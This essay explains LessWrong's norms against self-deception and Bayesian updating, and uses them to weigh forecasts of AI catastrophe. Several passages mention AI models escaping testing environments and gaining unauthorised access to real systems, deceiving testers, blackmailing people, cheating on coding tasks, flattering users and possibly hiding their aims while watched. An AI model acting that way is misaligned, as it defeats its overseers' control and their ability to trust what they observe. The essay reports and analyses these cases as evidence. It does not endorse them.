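# LessWrong's norms against self-deception, and how well they work on forecasts of catastrophe

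## What LessWrong is and the problem its norms address

LessWrong is an online forum for people who want to reason better. Its members try to hold beliefs that match the evidence, to say how sure they are, and to notice when they are fooling themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. The blogs, organisations and local groups that have grown up around it are usually called the rationalist community. Many people in this community think that advanced AI may kill everyone.

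### How the forum began

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to bring beliefs closer to reality. The blog's *About* page lists overconfidence, wishful thinking and "our bias to believe we have corrected for such biases" among the obstacles. Because of this last bias, a person can study bias for years and become much more confident without becoming less biased. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister site, LessWrong, which started with his old posts, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

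The new name reflects a modest aim, which is to make fewer errors while accepting that some are certain. LessWrong's welcome page opens with a verse by the Danish poet Piet Hein on the road to wisdom: "Err and err and err again but less and less and less." According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, activity on LessWrong had fallen by 2015 to a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after a full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017.

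The text that LessWrong recommends to newcomers is still the Sequences, a collection of posts that Yudkowsky wrote at a rate of about one a day and grouped by theme. The posts are about reasoning in general, but he wrote them with AI safety research in mind. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was running a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated that people on it could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and failed. He then withdrew to work on AI safety directly, but made less progress than he wanted. So he set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required, until there was a culture that could keep training researchers while he went back to the research.

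Yudkowsky gives a similar account in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He writes that many causes would win more support if people reasoned better, because their merits are easy to miss without some skill at reasoning. His AI organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an extreme example of such a cause. After years of getting stuck, he writes, he turned to "the job of creating rationalists".

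Yudkowsky developed the norms against self-deception partly to get a hearing for his forecast of catastrophe. A sceptic will say that he taught people a way of thinking because it led to his conclusion, so their later agreement is weak evidence that he is right. A defender can reply that someone who has a sound argument, and keeps meeting the same mistakes in response, has good reason to teach people to avoid them. The essay gives the defender some support, since Yudkowsky accepts in it that many of the people he trains will take no interest in his project, and he asks advocates to "temporarily shut up" about their own causes while they are teaching rationality. Still, this history makes it hard to present the community's worry about AI as a conclusion that neutral reasoners reached independently after their training. The team that runs LessWrong today writes on the welcome page that its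 members work there mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well.

The worry is about superintelligence, AI that can easily outthink people at most kinds of mental work. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls Yudkowsky the founder of the rationalist movement and the godfather of the "doomer" camp. Singal also notes that the camp's argument does not depend on malice, because a powerful enough system could kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI safety specialist, made this case to a general audience in a 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

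Until September 2026, few people outside the LessWrong community had reason to ask whether its members, who train themselves to doubt their own beliefs, could trust their own alarm about AI. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that some of the people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The news site Talking Points Memo soon pointed out that Coxon had spent formative years among London rationalists. Its commentator thought the number of "AI doomers" from that world was a reason for pause, but granted that AI would not be safe just because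 the people warning about it had absurd ideas.

The size of Coxon's audience does not help answer the question. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's post with a nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. One explanation Lichtenberg offers is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and which can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

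### Credence, evidence and bias

After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Rationalists call a probability like this a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes a claim. A number is more useful than a word such as "possible" because other people can ask where it came from and what would change it.

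Bayes' rule describes how a credence ought to change when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds in place of percentages. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because there is one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Updating means changing a credence in response to evidence.

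Suppose the evening forecast gave a 20% chance of rain overnight, and in the morning the street is wet. Rain would leave the street wet perhaps 90% of the time. Without rain it might still be wet 10% of the time, say because a cleaning lorry came past. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, which raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 9:4, a credence of about 69%. The roofs of the parked cars provide more evidence. They will be wet 90% of the time if it rained, but only 15% of the time if the lorry wet the street, because it sprays the road. Wet roofs have a likelihood ratio of 6, so they raise the odds to 54:4, or about 93%. Dry roofs would instead lower the credence to about 21%, close to the original 20%.

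A person can apply the rule to bad numbers as well as good ones. One way to check someone's numbers is to measure their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Checking this takes many predictions with known outcomes from the same person, so a single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. Scoring rules can also grade a whole record of forecasts.

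The numbers can be wrong in a systematic direction, and two kinds of error come up constantly on LessWrong. Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person steers, usually without noticing, toward a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Someone who has just paid too much for a car and finds fault with each bad review of it is probably doing this. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A mechanic who suspects a flat battery and checks only for symptoms that a flat battery would explain may not care what the fault turns out to be. Both errors can lead people to misapply Bayes' rule, either by misjudging the likelihood ratio of what they see or by choosing what to look at so that most of the evidence they meet points one way.

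### Why forecasts of catastrophe are hard to keep honest

Every number in the wet street example was based on some experience, because people have seen many wet streets and usually find out whether it rained. People making forecasts about an unprecedented technology have much less experience to use. They have no record of earlier cases from which to take the starting odds, and they have to judge the likelihood ratios for themselves.

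In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. People can disagree about how much more probable such an incident is if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. One person might say five times, because it shows developers losing control of their systems. Another might say 1.1 times, because engineers working on any new technology have accidents and learn from them. If both started out thinking catastrophe was 10% likely, the first ends up at about 36% and the second at about 11%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and neither will soon be able to check their estimate against what happens. If a wish or a fear had shifted someone's estimate from 1.1 to 5, or the reverse, it could easily go unnoticed.

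Psychologists have worked out fairly precisely when a person's judgement deserves trust in a situation like this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman compared their findings from opposite sides of the field. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, often by considering a single option and imagining how it would play out. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and had made one himself as a young man in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt certain about them.

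Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree and mostly did not. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled when a person works in an environment where certain signs reliably go with what happens next, has prolonged practice, and gets feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses on a ward for premature babies work under these conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. Long-range political forecasters don't work under these conditions, and Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. A forecaster's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends much more on how well the pieces of a story fit together than on their quality.

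A forecast that AI will cause human extinction meets none of these conditions. Nobody has watched a series of civilisations build machines more intelligent than themselves, so nobody knows which early signs lead to which outcomes or has practised reading them. Feedback is an even worse problem, because forecasters who are right about extinction will be dead, and those who are wrong may wait decades to find out, since each year of survival is compatible with a later disaster.

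Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A warning about AI could have the opposite effect and prevent the disaster it predicts. If governments and companies heed the warning and nothing terrible happens, observers will disagree about whether the precautions worked or the danger was never real.

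Expertise in AI does not solve this problem. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at one task and become overconfident at a related one, such as financial analysts who can judge whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an AI researcher may predict quite well what the next model will be able to do, and get prompt feedback on those predictions, without having any tested skill at predicting what superintelligence would do to humanity. This applies equally to researchers who feel sure that everything will be fine, because their intuition has had no more training on that question than the intuition of researchers who are alarmed.

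This argument is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitions, the judgements that come to mind without conscious reasoning, while Yudkowsky and others who forecast catastrophe offer long explicit arguments. Readers can examine an argument and reject a particular step, which they can't do with a hunch. But somebody still has to decide how plausible each premise is and how much each new piece of evidence should count, and on a subject with no track record those decisions are largely intuitive.

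## Changing belief in proportion to evidence

Probability theory limits which judgements a person can consistently hold together, though it cannot settle how much a piece of news about AI should count. Members of LessWrong use these limits to catch themselves treating evidence unfairly. One limit, which Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), is that the credence a person expects to hold, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the credence they hold now.

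### Why a test must be able to reassure

Yudkowsky's example comes from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because they believed witches took care to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. If a woman ran away, they said she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Someone who followed a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair and might find it reasonable, but Spee saw enough cases to realise that nothing a woman did could count in her favour.

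This is a mistake in arithmetic as well as an injustice. Write H for a hypothesis and E for something a person might observe. P(H) is their credence in H now, and P(H|E) is their credence in H once they have seen E. Either E will happen or it won't, so P(H) splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The chance that H and E are both true is the chance of E multiplied by the chance of H given E. The same goes for not-E, which gives:

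P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is an average of the two credences the person could end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, so the current credence must lie between them. If E would raise the credence, not-E must lower it, so an accuser who treats a good life as evidence of witchcraft has to treat a bad life as evidence of innocence.

Suppose someone's credence in an AI disaster is 10%, and a developer is about to test whether its new model deceives people. They expect the test to find deception with probability 0.8 if disaster is coming and 0.6 if it is not, since a model might deceive its testers even if no disaster follows. The overall probability of finding deception is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.62. Disaster accounts for 0.08 of this, so finding deception raises the credence to 0.08 ÷ 0.62, about 12.9%. A clean result has a probability of 0.38,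 and disaster accounts for 0.02 of this, so a clean result lowers the credence to about 5.3%.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Credence in disaster afterwards | Chance × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 62% | 12.9% | 8% |
| No deception | 38% | 5.3% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

The clean result moves the credence by 4.7 points and the bad result by 2.9, because the clean result is less expected. Someone who would find the bad result alarming has to let the clean one reassure them, and in this case by a larger amount.

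Counting only the results on one side causes a larger error as the tests add up. Suppose ten unrelated models take the test and six deceive, the number the person expected if no disaster is coming. Counting all ten results lowers the person's credence in disaster from 10% to about 4%, but counting only the six bad ones raises it to 38%. An optimist can make the same mistake. If eight of the ten deceive, the number the person expected if disaster is coming, counting all ten results raises the credence from 10% to 22%, but counting only the two clean ones lowers it to below 3%.

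People sometimes adopt this policy openly. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, recalls a 2018 conversation with someone worried about AI who offered to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". In other words, observations could make him more afraid, but only abstract reasoning could make him less so. Carlsmith allows that the remark was offhand, but says that evidence does not work that way.

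### Beliefs that rule something out

Evidence can support a belief only if the belief makes some observations more likely than others. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007). In one of his examples, someone drops a bowling ball from the roof of a building about 120 metres tall. If they know the strength of gravity, they expect to hear the crash five seconds later, and they have something to explain if they hear it after two. In another, a student learns that Wulky Wilkinsen, an invented writer, is "retropositional", and that retropositional writing shows "alienated resublimation". The student can repeat this in a quiz and still have no idea what to expect from Wilkinsen's books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs floating, and tests for them by asking which experiences a belief rules out.

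The probabilities a theory gives to all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%. The accusers Spee described behaved as if a witch had a 90% chance of having led a bad life and a 90% chance of having led a good one. A theory that fits every outcome equally well has to divide the 100% equally among them, so the evidence favors any rival that gave a higher probability to what happened.

This also means that failing to find evidence for a claim is evidence against it. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky uses an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. At a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, a senior California official, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were timing their attack,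 as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor. The United States went on to intern them. Saboteurs might wait, but a population without saboteurs is even more likely to commit no sabotage, so the absence of sabotage should have made Warren less sure that an attack was coming. How much less depends on how likely saboteurs were to have acted by then. Fossils, similarly, form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a species never existed.

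In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky breaks these rules in his book on AI with Soares. They are hardly neutral, since they founded an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics expect its work to destroy the world. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as evidence of alien drives when models blackmail people, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users, but call a model's friendliness weak evidence because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would let someone suspect a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of plotting to poison the office.

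They are only partly right, because bad behaviour can count for much more as evidence than good behaviour without breaking any rule. Suppose a safe model would behave well 99% of the time and a dangerous one 95% of the time. A single lapse multiplies the odds of danger by 5, while a single instance of good behaviour lowers them by only about 4%. Good behaviour is much more common, though, and 39 independent instances would cancel out one lapse. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the instances are not independent, because the same training produced all of them, so the thousandth friendly conversation adds very little to the first. That is fair, but it applies to repeated lapses too. And if openly hostile chatbots would have made them more confident of disaster, friendly ones must make them at least slightly less confident.

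### Evidence that an advocate has chosen

Much of what people hear about AI comes from someone who wants to persuade them. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) explains how to treat such evidence, using the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands tails two-thirds of the time. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

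Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips. If they picked the three flips before looking, each head doubles the odds and the answer is 89%. If they looked first and would have named three heads whenever at least three came up, the answer is only about 59%, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time. If they named every head they saw, the other seven flips were tails and the answer is about 6%. The listener has to update on the speaker's choice to report those flips, as well as on the flips themselves.

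The same discount can turn an advocate's argument into evidence against his claim. Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer whose job is to convince a buyer that a closed box contains a diamond. In a comment under the essay, he says the buyer's credence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop suddenly when the arguer finishes, because the buyer now knows that the arguer had nothing to add. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a statistical note on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, reaches a similar result. A listener who expects the best available case and hears a weak one can reasonably end up less convinced than before.

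Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, turns this into a practical method in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). He advises listeners to estimate how convincing a case would look given how selectively the speaker probably chose it, and to update only to the extent that the actual case is more or less convincing than that. So a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should ask how persuasive a book by two committed advocates would be if they were wrong, and do the same for an essay by the founders of an AI company. Readers should also allow for selection in news coverage, which is more likely to report a model breaking out of its testing environment than an uneventful test.

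Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who find an argument annoying usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to assume that there is more evidence in their favour that they haven't seen, so the new argument should still count. Hearing an advocate from each side helps, and he thinks it is almost as good as hearing from one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers. But many questions have more than two, and a debate between someone who expects extinction and someone who expects no trouble may bring out very little evidence about the outcomes in between.

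### Worry that a person can see coming

A person's current belief should also match the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing evidence that is still years away. Carlsmith noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried about AI whenever a new model came out, sometimes even when it was no better than they had expected. He argues that if they could predict this worry, they should have been more worried to begin with.

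He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of disaster at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But while GPT-6 is a long way off, they may imagine that even a scary-smart version would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so say 18% today.

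Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% estimate of the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. He then asked himself how he expected to feel when facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warranted. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

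The same reasoning limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. The chance that a credence will grow to x times its present size is at most 1 in x, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average future credence above today's. Someone at 1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Suppose they also say that a paper in a leading journal would take them to 10%, and that such a paper is 50% likely to appear. That possibility alone contributes five percentage points to the average, so 1% is too low. The same limit applies to pessimists becoming less worried. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster can give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

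People often shorten all this to the claim that nobody should be able to predict which way they will update. Demski puts that claim first on his list of mistakes. It leaves out the size of the change. A person who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer, because the likely small rise in their confidence is balanced by the small chance of a large fall.

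A person can even expect to become more worried about something they think is unlikely. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill everyone. The risk of death is 8% now, but there is an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign after a mile and raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and only slightly likely to be fatal, can similarly expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches. But the missing sign only justifies an estimate of 10%, so anyone who raises theirs to 50% needs other evidence, or their earlier estimate was wrong.

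Yudkowsky once described learning more about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved his opinion the same way, which seems to break the rule. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) discusses this puzzle. His own wording partly resolves it, because he adds that he should have been able to predict this. If so, his earlier opinion was wrong by his own standards, and he could have corrected it without waiting for the facts.

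Carlsmith's advice works only if the later self is the better judge. He gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that, once on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely. They should not become more afraid now, because being on the plane will frighten them without giving them evidence about crashes. Carlsmith trusts his future self's view of AI because that self will have seen much more, but he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could accept all of his arithmetic and still think that the fear people feel when they see an impressive machine is more like the phobia.

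### Where the method breaks

All of these calculations start from a list of hypotheses, which Bayes' rule does not provide. Suppose Warren had begun with three: a 50% chance that there were no saboteurs, a 25% chance that there were saboteurs who would strike as soon as they could, and a 25% chance that there were saboteurs waiting for an invasion. If the impatient saboteurs had an 80% chance of striking by February, the quiet lowers his credence in saboteurs from 50% to 37.5%, but raises his credence in patient saboteurs from 25% to about 31%. Warren could have been right to worry more about a timed attack, even though he was wrong to become surer that there were saboteurs. This works only if he had taken patient saboteurs seriously beforehand. If he thought of them in order to explain the quiet, he can't use the rule to decide what credence they should have had.

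A similar problem arises with AI. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply on LessWrong, argues that no current model can survive without people or take over, and that the best ones can probably detect when people are testing them. A dangerous model might therefore behave well for now. If that is right, good behaviour is little evidence against an AI that is waiting until it can win. It should still lower the overall credence in danger a little, because a careless AI would probably have revealed itself by now. The break-outs of summer 2026 make careless misbehaviour more credible and count slightly against the idea that models are hiding their aims until they can win.

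The hypotheses in which no disaster happens need to be worked out just as carefully. In the safety test example, the 0.6 chance of deception without disaster combines several futures. AI progress might stall, developers might learn to control their models, or deceptive models might stay too weak to do much harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about filtered evidence makes the general point that estimating how likely some evidence is if a theory is false requires examining the theory's rivals.

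Even with a complete list, the likelihoods are guesses, which a person's wishes can bias. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a LessWrong member who used to research the brain basis of bias, summarises experiments in which people typically rated the quality of arguments that suited them about 8 to 16% higher. The essay also argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is with AI. A rating is not a likelihood ratio, but suppose a similar bias made someone overstate every ratio by 10%. Twenty pieces of evidence that deserved no weight would then raise their estimate from 10% to 43%, without any one step looking unreasonable.

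People who know the mathematics well can also misapply it. Demski admits that he used a wrong version of the rule for some time. He had learned to distrust clever arguers, and concluded that he should ignore their arguments and ask only what had caused their beliefs. That would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof if its author had only ever looked for proofs on one side. Another mistake on his list is to dismiss a test because it can give only one answer. Demski can conclude that he is not dreaming by looking around and thinking carefully. He almost never manages to run this check while asleep, so he hardly ever learns from it that he is dreaming, but it is still good evidence when he completes it. He also warns against assuming that a claim is false because the speaker cannot give reasons for it.

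Defenders of the method reply that it is a standard for catching errors and that nobody needs to run it as a procedure. Karnofsky's *The Bayesian Mindset* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, describes theorems showing that people's decisions are in some way inconsistent or self-defeating unless they act as if they had put a probability and a value on each outcome. People can act this way without writing the numbers down. On this view, Bayes' rule is like the requirement that a company's accounts balance, which helps an accountant find mistakes but doesn't determine how the company should be run.

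The reply works for some kinds of error. We can see what was wrong with the witch trials without numbers, by asking what the accusers would have said if the woman had behaved differently. Carlsmith found his mistake with a single division, but it showed him only that his published estimate did not match the fear he expected to feel. He resolved the mismatch by raising the estimate, and he could equally well have decided that his future self would be more frightened than it should be.

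Carlsmith reports that his worry about AI rises and falls from day to day. A reader of his essay calculated that someone who updates correctly should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The standard can be used to detect this error, but not to determine whether 20% or 30% is closer to the truth. It can also produce false alarms when probabilities are very small. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the odds that the next president will be a potato at one in 10^50 and, a second later, at one in 10^40. The stated probability has grown ten billion times without any evidence, but neither number was a real estimate, so there is no error to correct.

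Beliefs can pass this consistency check and still be false. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain, and expects no evidence to change that, can be perfectly consistent. People can also easily cheat the check by choosing their likelihoods after they know the result, since almost anything can seem expected in hindsight. Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions in advance for a similar reason. If someone says before a safety test how likely it is to find deception if disaster is coming, and how likely if it is not, they have committed to how much a clean result should reassure them.

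## Catching reasoning that starts from its conclusion

Writing down predictions before a test stops people from adjusting them afterwards. It helps less when someone decided what to believe long ago and has been collecting reasons ever since. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that reasons collected this way do not make the conclusion more reliable. Over the next year or so, he described several techniques for noticing the habit in oneself.

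### When the conclusion comes first

Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The clues are imperfect, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever box's owner pays him more, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with every clue that favours B and leaves out every clue that favours A.

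Suppose he does this at 1,000 auctions, and the owners know nothing about what is in their boxes. The owner of box B wins about 500 times, and in about 250 of those auctions the diamond is in box B. Once the arguer has written his last line, adding more reasons above it doesn't change that number. Yudkowsky compares him with a curious inquirer who first lists the clues on both boxes, then works out an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. With different clues, she would have written a different number. If she is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 boxes she rates at 85% contain a diamond.

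The blue stamp is still evidence, after the usual discount for filtering, but the arguer's verdict tells the buyer only who paid more.

The same person can also choose the conclusion and argue for it. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver hears his brakes squeal, dreads the repair bill, and looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. His real rule is never to repair anything expensive. His chance of a crash depends on how good that rule is, and the arguments he thinks of later won't change that chance.

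Taken literally, this would condemn a mathematician who guesses a theorem and then looks for a proof. *Against the Bottom Line*, a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, gives a more useful version, which judges a conclusion by how well the process behind it usually works, whether that process is physics or a Ouija board. Starting with a guess does no harm if contrary evidence would make the person drop it. The driver went wrong because no amount of squealing would have changed his mind.

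As with filtered evidence, Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of reasoning that starts from its conclusion as an excuse to ignore opponents. He meant it as a caution about one's own thinking.

Two invented researchers can illustrate his techniques. Ana runs a donor-funded group that studies how AI might escape human control, and has publicly said that disaster is likely. Ben leads research at a company that sells AI models, and has publicly said that the danger is exaggerated. Either would lose their reputation and much of their income by changing sides.

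### Deciding when to stop looking

Most real decisions involve choosing when to stop gathering evidence. Someone buying a house, for example, has to decide when they have seen enough houses. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Yudkowsky points out that a hidden motive can influence this choice even if the person weighs each piece of evidence fairly. Motivated stopping means ending the search because the current answer is comfortable, and motivated continuation means asking for more evidence because the current answer is uncomfortable.

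Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the wish to smoke. He was also a smoker and a consultant to tobacco firms. Asking for more evidence can be slow and expensive, even when it sounds responsible. Yudkowsky sees no virtue in refusing to use the evidence one already has, since a person can always change their mind later.

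He says people should suspect motivated stopping when they have reached a comfortable conclusion without checking evidence that is quick and easy to get. They should suspect motivated continuation when the evidence so far goes against the conclusion they want and they ask for more of a kind that they know will not arrive soon.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model showed no sign of deceiving its testers. Ana replies that nobody can conclude anything until researchers can read a model's aims directly from its inner workings, which may take ten years. A month later another model does deceive its testers, and she adds the result to her slides that afternoon. She has not opened the appendix, where she could check in five minutes whether the testers had instructed the model to lie. Ben accepts the first result from the press release. After the second, he wants three other laboratories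 to repeat the test before anyone slows down development.

Ana might have a good reason to discount the clean result, since a dangerous model could behave well while people are watching. But she should be able to give that reason before she knows how the test came out. She and Ben could each decide in advance how thoroughly to check the result, whatever it is.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) looks for the same habits in AI agents that analyse data. An agent shows "asymmetric search" if it searches harder when the evidence conflicts with its existing belief. Showing that this is motivated reasoning requires a detailed record of each step in the analysis. Software can keep such a record, though people seldom do.

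### Weak points and lines of retreat

A person can search hard for flaws in a belief and still search in the wrong place. In *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Orthodox Judaism, which he left and which he says has a real tradition of questioning. A rabbi might bring up the conflict between the seven days of creation and the age of the universe, because he has a clever answer ready. Believers are much less likely to ask why God killed the firstborn of Egypt to free the slaves when he could have moved them out of the country. Yudkowsky thinks people instinctively doubt their beliefs where they have a comforting reply, and then stop at that reply. He advises them to think about whatever hurts most, and to ask what an intelligent opponent would say to their first answer and then to their second.

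Ana has explained a hundred times why people might not be able to switch off a dangerous AI, and she feels a little surer each time. It would hurt more to consider that ordinary engineering may solve her problem as a side effect of making models useful, which would mean her ten years of work were unnecessary. Ben enjoys making fun of killer robots in films, but not thinking about the models that broke out of their testing environments in 2026, or about how his own company would regain control of a system that could outthink its staff.

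Pain is only a rough guide, because it reflects a person's attachment to a belief more than the strength of the objection. A sneer about Ana's motives may hurt her more than a sound technical argument. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd suspects that people sometimes remember the most irritating arguments against them instead of the best ones, and so answer a weak version of the other side's case.

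Some possibilities are too frightening for people to consider, and *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) is about making them less frightening. Yudkowsky recalls talking to a woman who believed in souls and had never asked herself how she knew. He suggested that she assume there are no souls and picture in detail what she would do, without arguing about whether the assumption was true. He compares this to a worker who fears being laid off. The worker can better judge how likely that is after working out how long their savings would last and what other jobs are available.

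Ana would assume that AI is safe and plan the following year. Her skill at testing software would get her another job, though some conversations with donors would be awkward. She could also look forward to an ordinary old age. Ben would assume that AI is likely to kill people, and work out what to do about his job and shares and how to live with having helped to build it.

Ben's exercise is harder. Yudkowsky reassures readers that people adapt to terrible events better than they expect, citing people who become paralysed, but nobody adapts to extinction. Ana has to imagine a safer world to retreat from her belief, while Ben has to imagine a more dangerous one, so the technique probably makes it easier to give up alarm than complacency.

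Yudkowsky credits a contingency plan with helping him change his own mind about AI. He had spent years finding reasons not to work on giving AI good morals, but by 2001 he was working on it anyway, in case his main theory was wrong. That work gave him an alternative when he later abandoned the theory.

A reader of the essay objected that picturing another world is not an argument that we live in it. Yudkowsky agrees and tells people to count the evidence on both sides just as strictly afterwards. But imagining something in detail may make it feel more likely, so Ben should be wary if he becomes much more worried during the exercise without learning anything new.

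### The crisis of faith

Yudkowsky recommends setting aside several hours for what he calls a crisis of faith about beliefs that ordinary doubt doesn't affect. *Crisis of Faith* lists five signs that a belief may need one. The person has held the belief for a long time, knows the usual objections and replies, and has spent money or time on it or defended it in public. It also matters to them emotionally and has become part of who they are. None of these signs means the belief is false, and Yudkowsky says they also apply to Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution.

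All five apply to Ana and Ben. Each would get a good night's sleep, find somewhere quiet, and try to look at the question as if for the first time. The hardest part is questioning their standard replies as well as their beliefs. Ana often tells donors that an intelligent machine need not have good aims. She would have to ask how far this is true of machines that learn from human writing. Ben likes to say that people have always been afraid of new technology. He would have to ask whether any earlier technology could make plans of its own.

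Neither should know in advance what they will conclude by the end of the day. By conservation of expected evidence, Ana cannot expect new considerations, on average, to make her more worried. If she is sure she will end up as worried as she started, she is not really asking the question. Yudkowsky warns against going through the motions just to be able to say one has doubted. He says one should try as hard as a believer would have to try to leave a religion.

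Nobody can check the result. If Ana spends the day on this and still expects disaster, she may have tested a true belief or failed to test a false one, and both would feel the same to her. The essay's main example is religion, which Yudkowsky had already rejected, so it shows little about how the method would work on a question whose answer he did not know. The essay also contains no data on how often people who try the method end up with more accurate beliefs.

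### How people treat evidence they dislike

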